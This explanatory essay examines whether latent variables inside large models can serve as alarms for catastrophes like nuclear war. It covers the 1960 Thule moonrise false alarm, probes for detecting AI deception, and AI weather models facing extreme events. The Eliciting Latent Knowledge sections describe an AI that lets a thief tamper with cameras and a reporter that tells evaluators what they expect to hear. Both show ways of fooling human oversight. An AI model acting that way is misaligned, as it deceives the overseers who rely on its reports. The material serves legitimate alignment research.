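# Latent variables as warning indicators for catastrophic events, and what they represent

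## What is the proposed alarm, and what could be wrong with it?

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical or machine-learning model uses to explain or predict its data but that nobody observes directly. AI safety researchers have asked whether such a variable could serve as a warning indicator. Developers would find the part of a large model whose value changes when some catastrophe begins, label it "a nuclear exchange has been initiated", for example, and connect an alarm to it. The label is the developers' interpretation and can be wrong, because the variable may track something that has only been correlated with the catastrophe, or with its absence, in the data so far. The central thought experiment on this subject, the Moonrise Problem, is named after a false alarm in October 1960.

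### The false alarm at Thule

In the late 1950s the United States began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of three radar sites meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960. Each of its four search antennas was 165 feet high and 400 feet wide and sent out two flat beams, or fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer used the position, course and speed of whatever crossed the fans to estimate its trajectory and rough point of impact.

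Four days later the moon rose through the fans. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the Air Defense Command, its echoes appeared first in the lower fan and 20 minutes later in the upper one. They set off a level-five alarm, then the highest, at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs. No predictions of impact followed, so the staff treated the alarm as false, and engineers later found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, agrees and adds that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also dismissed the alarm.

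The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used the episode in an argument about software in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. In his account, the system reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles, and an informal conference decided that this could not be right. International tension was fairly low, the radar was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith took the story from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports from December 1960. The official histories confirm the date, the moon's role and the lack of any counterattack. They are also consistent with his remark that the designers had not foreseen the problem. As Ray summarizes it, the 1957 requirement called for the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena but did not mention the moon.

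The histories differ from Smith on why everyone stayed calm. They mention neither Khrushchev nor a conference, and attribute the calm to the missing impact predictions. Both accounts could be true, and military historians had some reason to make the system look good, but their histories rest on better records than Smith's account does. In their version, the system's own output exposed the false alarm, because the moon did not produce the impact predictions that a real attack would have. Thule might have had more such clues if a separate tracking radar, meant partly to reduce false alarms, had not been missing that October because of the budget.

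Some accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, an early 1960s profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer behind the system, describes bombers poised on runways across the continent. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the warning had a stated certainty of 99.9 percent, a figure that appears in neither official history. Wright also notes that sources disagree about whether the response was calm or panicked.

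### What a proof of correctness covers

Smith wanted to know whether mathematical proof could have prevented the alarm. In program verification, a branch of computer science, an engineer writes a specification, which describes in a formal language what must be achieved, and a program, which lists the steps for achieving it. A proof then shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

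His example is a factoring program whose specification requires two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves it correct, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the specification left out a condition that everybody had in mind. Even if the specification also says that neither number may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

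One can fix the factoring example in a few minutes because everyone knows what the right answer looks like. The deeper problem is that the specification and the program both use the terms of a model, which keeps some details of the world and drops the rest. Proofs concern the link between the computer and the model. Smith holds that no theory covers the link between the model and the world, and that such systems commonly fail there. The engineers' model for Thule left out the moon. A specification written in that model's terms would have left it out too, so the program could have been proved to meet its specification and the alarm would still have sounded. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

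Time's account, though dramatic, supports him on this. It reports that the radars met every specification and worked too well that night. Nothing broke at Thule, whereas the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) traces the false alerts of June 1980 mainly to a failed 46-cent chip. The chip put twos where there should have been zeros in routine messages about the number of missiles launched.

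The false alarms continued after the fix for the moon. Ray reports that the next ones came from vehicles driving near the reflectors, signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, and then satellites and their fragments. Engineers dealt with each source after it had caused a false alarm. Smith's paper closes by predicting that there will always be another unforeseen event like the moonrise.

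This does less damage to the idea of proof than it may seem, if the verification researcher Lawrence Paulson is right. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he answers a similar critique by saying that to prove a theorem about the real world means to prove it about a mathematical model, which people then use to make predictions they can check. He grants that a model that is accurate today may fail tomorrow. The software-safety specialist Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes in a blog post on Smith's paper, likewise writes that formal verification can show only "the consistency of two formal models". There is little dispute about the logic, then, but some models have been checked far more than others. Newton's laws have been checked a great deal, while a warning system for nuclear war has never had the check that matters most, against a real attack.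 Smith points out that simulated attacks do not fill the gap, since whoever writes the simulation builds it from the same model.

He also describes how the goal changes as it passes down to the engineers. The people want peace. The President takes that to mean a strong defense, the Defense Department takes it to mean nuclear weapons, the weapons designers ask for a system to monitor radar signals, and a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. This raises the question of whose intention a "correct" program carries out, and the same question applies when the program responds to a variable inside a neural network.

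### The Moonrise Problem and its vocabulary

*The Moonrise Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from Smith's opening page. It accepts that no amount of program verification would have helped, but claims that the problem can be solved in principle. According to the post, engineers could build warning software that copes with moonrises without having thought of them or collected exhaustive data on them. They could even prove that the software will, with high probability, keep working in situations nobody planned for. The proof would concern the inside of a machine-learning system, and a harmless example can introduce the terms needed to follow it.

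Suppose a marina keeps three records each day: a barometer reading, a photograph of the jetty and the manager's log. A generative model of these records is a model that can produce made-up days resembling the real ones. It draws some random numbers z and passes them through a learned function, and out comes a day x whose parts fit together, with low pressure, spray in the photograph and a log entry about boats staying in. Image generators work in roughly this way. In symbols, the model assigns each possible day the probability

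p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz,

where p(z) is the distribution of the random numbers and p(x | z) is the probability of the day's records given those numbers. The same model can also predict. Fix the barometer reading and the log, and the laws of probability give the chance of each possible photograph.

One hidden quantity, whether there is a storm, explains why pressure, spray and log entries change together, though none of these three records is the storm itself. A model that has such a quantity can predict each record from the others. The hidden quantity is called a latent variable, or latent for short.

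If the model is a neural network, any trace of the storm must be in its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Real networks compute a vast number of activations, but in a simplified example with two, Tuesday's records might produce 2 and 5. A direction in activation space is a fixed set of weights for these numbers. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 place Tuesday at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 along the direction. If stormy days tend to lie further along it than calm ones, the direction carries information about storms. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. To train this one, people would label some past days "storm" or "calm", and a fitting procedure would choose the weights and cutoff that best separate the two groups. If the cutoff were 4, the probe would classify Tuesday as a storm because 5.2 is above it.

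Suppose the probe gives two stormy days the scores 9 and 6, and three calm days 7, 3 and 2. At a cutoff of 4, it catches both storms but also flags the calm day that scored 7, which is a false positive. Raising the cutoff to 8 removes the false positive, but the storm that scored 6 now gets no warning, which is a miss. A common measure of a detector, the AUROC, doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Here the stormy day scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a stormy and a calm day, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

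Now suppose the manager hoists a red flag before every storm, in view of the camera. On the labeled days, flag and storm always coincide, so a probe that detects only the flag would reach an AUROC of 1, like a probe that detects the storm. The flag is a proxy, meaning that it has coincided with the thing people care about in the data so far but may not always do so. The flag probe gives a false positive when the manager raises the flag for a drill on a calm afternoon, and it misses a storm when he sleeps through a gale one night and leaves the flag down. Such a difference between the data a system was fitted on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

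A similar change had happened at Thule. An April 1961 assessment by the Pentagon's research and engineering office (DDR&E, 1961) notes that a radar echo from the moon had been remarkable a few years earlier, but radars with powerful new transmitters now picked them up in large numbers. With a weak radar, a strong echo from above the horizon was a reliable sign of something near the Earth. The new transmitters made that sign unreliable because a strong echo could now also come from the moon.

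The system in *The Moonrise Problem* is a world-scale version of the marina model. Its records include satellite images, radar readings and newspaper text, such as reports of Khrushchev's travels. The post leaves the training method to future work and assumes that the system keeps learning while in use and predicts raw data well even under new conditions. The records have no channel in which people mark whether a nuclear exchange has begun, because there are no real examples to enter. Instead, the post assumes that the system has formed its own internal indicator, which it calls the latent variable for the initiation of nuclear exchange. It describes a single neuron as a possible but doubtful form for this indicator, a direction in the activations as more plausible, and an encoding that nobody has yet worked out as more likely still.

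The question is then which properties of that latent would together establish that an alarm built on it will work robustly, rather than just happen to work. People must also be able in principle to prove these properties, if they hold. The author offers a tentative list, meant to tie the latent to the human concept of a nuclear exchange, and says that it may well be incomplete.

One commenter objected that nobody can estimate the probability of a moonrise error when failure would end the world. The commenter cited the agreement between the American and Chinese presidents, reported in November 2024, that humans and not AI should control nuclear weapons. This is a strong reason not to let an alarm launch anything, but the post is about a warning, and the people who receive it still need to know what it means.

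### Four things the latent could stand for

The assumption that the system predicts well gives only limited support to the label. A system that predicts radar readings needs some variable for what the radar is picking up. It also needs one for what the officers on duty believe, to predict the movements of aircraft and the messages between bases, and one for what people are talking about, to predict newspapers. So a highly capable system probably contains good representations of all the likely proxies, and the developers have to pick the right variable from among closely related ones. Four candidates cover most of the ways the label could be right or wrong.

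- The event itself. The latent is high when someone has initiated a nuclear exchange, and otherwise low.
- A missile-like sensor signal. The latent is high when radars or satellites register what an attack would look like to them, whatever the source.
- The operators' belief that an attack is under way. The latent is high when the people at the consoles think missiles are coming.
- Talk about nuclear war. The latent is high when newspapers, speeches and messages are full of it.

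All four would be high in an all-out attack that everyone sees coming, but in other situations some would be high and others low. Two of the situations below are historical.

| Situation | The event itself | Missile-like sensor signal | Operators' belief | Talk about nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule, 5 October 1960 | no | yes | no, by the official histories | little |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | no | no | yes, among some officials, for some minutes | none yet |
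| A war scare in the press while the radars stay quiet | no | no | no | yes |
| A surprise missile from a submarine near the coast, early 1960s | yes | no | no | no |

People can believe that an attack is under way when there is none, as happened on the night of 9 November 1979, when software that simulated a Soviet attack fed NORAD's live displays. (Smith blames an operator who mounted the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that version a distortion.) According to Robert Gates's later account, which the Archive reprints, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call the President, he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Yet NORAD's officers said afterwards that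 they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. A latent for "the operators' belief" would therefore have to represent a particular person's belief, since the people involved that night believed different things.

An alarm on any of the three proxies would have missed the submarine in the last row, staying silent until the warheads landed. Wainstein and colleagues explain that the northern radars were not designed to detect missiles from submarines off the American coast, and that before a special radar network was built in the later 1960s, a few well-handled submarines could have fired without warning.

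The historical record includes cases where there were signals of an attack, belief in one, or a great deal of talk about one, but no attack came. It includes no nuclear exchange, with or without the usual signs.

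## Why not train the alarm on examples of the event?

The usual way to build a detector is to train a learning system on many labeled cases so that it learns what separates them. For a nuclear alarm, engineers would add a one-bit channel to the system's data that is 1 once a nuclear exchange has begun and 0 otherwise, and train the system to predict that bit along with everything else. *The Moonrise Problem* rejects this design because there are no real cases of a present-day exchange to supply examples where the bit is 1. The paper mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki but says they would probably mislead. In 1945 aircraft carried the bombs, and only one country had any, so no other country could retaliate with them.

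Engineers could invent the missing examples by writing scripts for attacks, computing what the radars and satellites would register, making up the headlines for the week before, and setting the bit to 1. The post objects, much as Smith did to simulated attacks, that the engineers would leave out whatever they had not foreseen. Real data would help with a case like the moon, since a radar that has run for a month has recorded moonrises with the bit at 0. But the real data contains no attacks, so anything peculiar to a real attack would appear in the training examples only if the engineers had thought of it.

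The examples would also differ in origin, a problem the post does not mention. If every 1 came from a simulator and every 0 from the real world, any trace the simulator left, such as noise that is slightly too regular, would separate the two groups perfectly. The system could then get every training example right by detecting simulations. Such an alarm might well have sounded on 9 November 1979, when a simulated attack reached NORAD's live displays, and it might stay silent during a real attack. Simulating peaceful days as well would make the trace less useful for telling the groups apart, but those days would also contain only what their designers had thought of.

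### What a run of successful drills can show

Suppose the alarm has caught every simulated attack so far, and let p be the chance that it misses an attack of the simulated kind. If the n simulated attacks are independent, the chance of no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the alarm catches all n attacks, its miss rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 30 attacks, that limit is 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. For real attacks, n is 0, so the record fits every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally well.

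The calculation assumes that the simulated attacks are independent. Thirty simulations that differ only in the hour of launch are closer to one test than to thirty. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the drills. Suppose, for illustration, that one real attack in five would be of a kind nobody had simulated, and that the alarm misses all of these. After 30 clean drills, the overall miss rate could still be as high as 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.095, or about 28%. Even thirty thousand more drills of the same kind could not bring that below 20%. We also can't learn from drills whether the true share of unsimulated attacks is one in five or one in fifty. In the early 1960s, anyone who simulated only missiles coming over the Arctic would have left out a missile launched from a submarine near the American coast.

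Quiet days are plentiful, so engineers can at least count false alarms on real data.

### Probes trained on one to ten real examples

A probe on a large model might need very few positive examples if the property is already present in the model's activations, because the probe only has to find it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this for a different kind of rare event, an AI system deceiving its users. Developers who want to catch such deception may one day have thousands of records of good behavior and only one to three confirmed cases of bad behavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether a probe could learn from so few positive examples, and whether the many ordinary cases would help.

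One task was to tell spam from legitimate email in the Enron collection, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9b. The other used MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In MASK, the model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then answers it again under pressure, for instance when the prompt adds that the user's boss insists on a wrong year. The researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that a false answer under pressure counted as dishonesty rather than ignorance. They filtered the emails in a similar way.

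They then compared balanced training, which used equal numbers of positives and negatives (three spam emails and three legitimate ones, for example), with imbalanced training, which used all the negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. In imbalanced training, the fitting procedure for the linear probes also gave the rare class extra weight. The table shows the effect of the extra negatives, averaged over the five best probes. Its last column gives the change in the share of positives caught at a cutoff where 1% of negatives set off the detector. The text-message results come from testing the probes trained on email on a separate collection of text messages.

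| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in share of positives caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty questions | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty questions | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by about 0.05. The benefit mostly disappeared with more positives. It also did not clearly carry over from email to text messages, a fairly mild distribution shift. On text messages, the probes trained with extra negatives caught a smaller share of the spam than those trained on balanced data.

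Synthetic examples also helped in small numbers. The researchers gave a language model the real spam emails and had it write similar ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At 10 and 20 times the original number, performance fell, especially when there were very few real emails to start with. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to fit the style of the generated text, and when they read the generated emails, they found some of them very similar to each other. One type of probe kept improving even at the high ratios, but a decline is the kind of failure to expect when most of the positives come from the same artificial source.

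This is encouraging for monitoring rare behavior that has happened at least once. It also fits the hope in *The Moonrise Problem* that a capable system already has an indicator for the target event, which people only have to locate. Larger models in the experiment tended to need fewer positive examples, though not in every comparison. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, as the researchers point out. The training text of such models also probably included a lot of spam and lies. It contains many passages about nuclear war too, in novels and histories, but a probe fitted to those passages would be at least as likely to detect talk about nuclear war as the event itself.

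Going from one positive example to none is also a bigger loss than going from ten to one. The simplest type of probe in the experiment compares each new case with the average activation of the positives, which can't be calculated without any positives. Even the runs that trained on a single spam email needed many more real ones for testing, since half the test set was spam. Without those test emails, nobody could have calculated an AUROC or known that the probe worked.

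### Does a good predictor stay good in conditions it has not met?

Instead of using examples, *The Moonrise Problem* assumes that the system predicts well even under new conditions. This is partly for a practical reason, which is that the assumption excludes failures nobody could otherwise rule out, such as a sudden change in the laws of physics. The paper also argues that a system that doesn't satisfy the assumption simply lacks ability, so it is probably not that dangerous yet. This is reasonable for a theoretical problem, but if people are going to depend on an alarm, somebody has to check the assumption. Weather forecasting gives some idea of how. AI weather models predict physical measurements and beat physics-based models on many standard scores, and the archives hold enough extreme events for researchers to withhold some from a model's training and test it on them afterwards.

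In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers, so the researchers deleted every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they made a second set of the same size by deleting only other samples. A third set lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, and a fourth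 only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

The test consisted of 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Models trained on the full or control data forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, while models trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control models predicted that its pressure would fall below 970. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 for all five days. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

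In an alarm, these errors would be missed events, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong. The same models did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so a developer who relied on the usual scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The models that lacked strong cyclones in only one basin did much better there. They forecast pressures well below 970 for many of the storms, and for 3 of 13 in the Western Pacific they matched the models trained on the full data. They had evidently learned something useful from strong cyclones elsewhere. They had not learned it from winter storms in the middle latitudes, although even the most reduced training set contained many with pressures below 988. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in physics. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, while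 temperature contrasts between air masses drive a winter storm, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The models therefore lacked examples of pressures that low in storms that work like tropical cyclones.

Researchers disagree about whether this applies to newer models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi against the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution model, which solves physical equations. They counted a record whenever a place exceeded its own 1979–2017 extreme for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though one event often set records at many neighboring places. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better overall, but the physics-based model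 forecast the records better at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the old record was exceeded, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. Their forecasts of records were also correlated with each other, so several AI alarms may not make up for each other's misses.

Two papers from October 2026 argue that much of this comes from the type of forecast. The three AI models each give a single value, and training pushes that value towards the average of what might happen. On days that turn out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low, and the error grows with how extreme the day is. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 37, 38, 39 or 42. The average is 38.4, which is below the record, although the chance of breaking it is one in five. An alarm based on that probability could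 give a warning when one based on the average would not.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes, handled record heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45% of the records lay above every member of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. The gap was smaller against readings from weather stations, where about half the records lay above every member of the AI ensembles and 62 to 63% lay above every member of the physics-based one. The result also depends on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as true. One reconstruction contained 622,799 records for the year and another 795,818, but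 they had only 317,268 in common. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) argues more generally that a model's performance depends on the data, the task, the measure and the method of comparison.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts further past the old records than the first paper did, measuring the distance in units of how much a place's monthly extremes usually vary from year to year. Its score penalizes both missed records and false alarms. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18 to 34% at the record itself and by 55 to 62% at two units beyond it. However, only 28 observations were that extreme, some perhaps from the same heat wave, and most of the gain came from the other days. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred.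 On the 28 observations, three of the four AI models had larger errors than the physics-based ensemble. For extreme cold, all four did better than it on the events that happened. The heat results show that an overall score can improve while forecasts of the actual extremes, which an alarm depends on, get worse.

Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits beyond the training data. Both papers test records for a particular place, and a record in one place can be familiar weather in another. In April 2024, rain in Dubai reached about twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The review attributes this to similar events from other regions in the training data. That agrees with the result of the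 cyclone experiment when strong cyclones were missing from the training data for only one ocean basin. The new work therefore answers much of Zhang and colleagues' case about heat, but it does not overturn their result for cyclones when the training data contained no strong ones from any region.

Newer models still have trouble predicting storm strength, even when their training data include strong cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three recent probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. The best of them, FGN, predicted location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But FGN and GenCast, another of the three, still underestimated the strongest winds. Their wind distributions were close to that of ERA5, the dataset they were first trained on, which itself understates cyclone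 winds. A faulty record of an event can therefore bias a model even after further training on better data.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a rainfall model for southeast Texas. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and had the model continue each from its first hours of rain. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its true peak. The model did extrapolate, but over two Houston watersheds its median continuation of Harvey gave 268 millimeters of rain in a day, against 168 in the reference data. The paper's introduction and results also give different figures for one of its flood experiments. And because the researchers instructed the model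 to produce an extreme storm, the result doesn't show that it would recognize one that had started.

How far a world-scale predictor could be trusted at the start of a nuclear exchange would then depend on whether its data contain events that work the same way. Missile tests, conventional wars and past crises have some elements in common with a nuclear exchange. They might help as much as cyclones from another ocean did, or as little as winter storms did, even though those storms had equally low pressures. Researchers could test this for cyclones by withholding recorded storms, but there is no recorded nuclear exchange to withhold.

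## Why does correct feedback in training leave the alarm's meaning open?

Developers might get around the missing examples by training the system on questions whose answers they know, and later asking it whether a nuclear exchange has begun. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained why this could fail even if people never gave a wrong answer in training. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report what its computation implies about things that people cannot observe.

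### The guarded diamond

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI runs it with the help of a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to footage they like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the footage would still look perfect.

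The predictor must account for the picture in front of the lens to predict that footage, so its computation must reflect the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope its answers will stay correct in cases they can't judge.

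Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor's variables imply about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's location and answers "in the room" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator answers with whatever a person who watched the footage would conclude. Both get every easy question right, but after a perfectly hidden theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

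Harder training questions can rule out a reporter that imitates a poorly informed observer, but not one that imitates the best-informed evaluator the developers can provide. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault, secretly tampers with it and supplies the correct labels. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that imitates an observer who thinks of only a few other weaknesses gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right, but would still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants would help the evaluators catch more tampering, but a reporter could still imitate the assisted evaluators and miss whatever they miss.

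### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this informal argument into definitions and theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for a system's decision and its reward. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. These measurements are observable because the system receives them as inputs. Sunshine, which affects the measurements but is not in the reports, is latent.

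"Latent" here describes something in the world that a particular party doesn't observe, whereas the latent in *The Moonrise Problem* is a quantity inside a model. The same thing can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. For training, the relevant party is the developers, because they can't base a reward directly on something they don't observe. The start of a nuclear exchange is latent for anyone who sees only displays.

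The next distinction is between truthfulness and honesty. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful when Y = y. It is honest when y is the most probable value according to the system's own model, given its observations o:

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′.

The subscript A marks the system's model, which may differ from the true one. A soccer referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy is still honest, though not truthful, when he repeats one of the linesman's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a system that is capable enough and whose observations determine the answer. This suggests developers could make a system honest by rewarding true answers.

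An alarm needs both conditions. If a submarine's missile leaves no trace in any of the system's data, even an honest alarm will stay silent.

### Five cases that fit two meanings

During training, an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. Let E be the evaluator's verdict about Y. The system earns a reward when its answer matches E. Friedl and colleagues call a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer its evaluator would judge true, whatever its own model implies. This generalizes the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a program.

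Suppose the developers train a nuclear alarm on the first five cases below, and the evaluators see what the operators see. In the simulated cases, "yes" means that the script contains an attack.

| Case | Attack | Operators would conclude "attack" | In training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet night | no | no | yes |
| Moonrise that the operators recognize | no | no | yes |
| War scare in the press, quiet radars | no | no | yes |
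| Simulated missiles over the Arctic | yes | yes | yes |
| Simulated missiles from a submarine within radar range | yes | yes | yes |
| Missiles in flight while a software fault keeps the displays quiet | yes | no | no |

An honest alarm and an evaluation simulator both get all five training cases right, and five million more cases of the same five kinds would not distinguish them. They differ in the last case, which is the counterpart of the picture in front of the camera and roughly the reverse of the false alarm of November 1979. If the system's other data reveal the launch in that case, the honest alarm sounds and the evaluation simulator does not.

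This situation is formally called goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is optimal for both under every training distribution. Here, one goal is to give the most probable true answer and the other is to match E.

Theorem 5.2 follows from considering an evaluation simulator, a system that is competent at matching E under all conditions. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the simulator's answers there are also the best possible answers about Y and earn the full reward. Under some new condition the evaluator does make mistakes, and the simulator repeats them. A training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce any system that behaves optimally on the training distributions. Such a strategy may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, even though all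 the feedback was correct.

Incorrect feedback can be worse. Suppose the evaluators add the night of 9 November 1979 to the training cases and label it an attack because the exercise data on the displays convinced them. The honest alarm outputs "no attack" and loses a point, while the evaluation simulator scores six out of six. The two scored equally on the correctly labeled cases, so the reward now favors the simulator. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

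A mistake is learnable if the best guess about the verdict differs from the best guess about the truth, given what the system observes:

argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o),

where argmax_y picks out the most probable value y. Random slips do not meet this condition. If a tired evaluator ticks the wrong box in one case out of fifty, for no reason that shows in the data, the best guess about the tick is still the truth. But if the evaluators go wrong whenever exercise software reaches the displays, a capable system can learn when that happens.

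Real training does not find the exact optimum, so very rare mistakes in the feedback may do no harm. Christiano and colleagues think that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, developers could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest using AI critics to point out how an evaluator might be wrong, and giving no verdict in doubtful cases. Leaving out those cases is a drawback for an alarm, because they are also the cases where the event and what operators would believe are most likely to differ.

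The developers could instead wait for an investigation to establish what happened and then label the 1979 case "no attack". That label would count against an alarm that reproduces the belief of the officials who were convinced that night. Past false alarms are useful for this reason, but none of them involved an attack. An alarm that responds only when the operators are convinced and a second warning system agrees with them would also give the right answer in the 1979 case, but it would still be silent in the case in the last row of the table.

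### Where the theorems stop

Theorem 5.2 is narrower than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. It covers strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable systems, and it rules out only certainty of an honest result. A method that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. Actual training also favors some systems over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. If honest reporting were the simpler function, ordinary training might usually produce it.

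It is hard to tell whether a direct translator or a human simulator is simpler. A direct translator only has to locate the predictor's information about the diamond, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the human model stays the same size as predictors grow, while the translation may keep getting longer. Simulation might be even simpler in a world-scale system, which already needs a variable for what the officers believe, so a reporter would only have to read out that variable.

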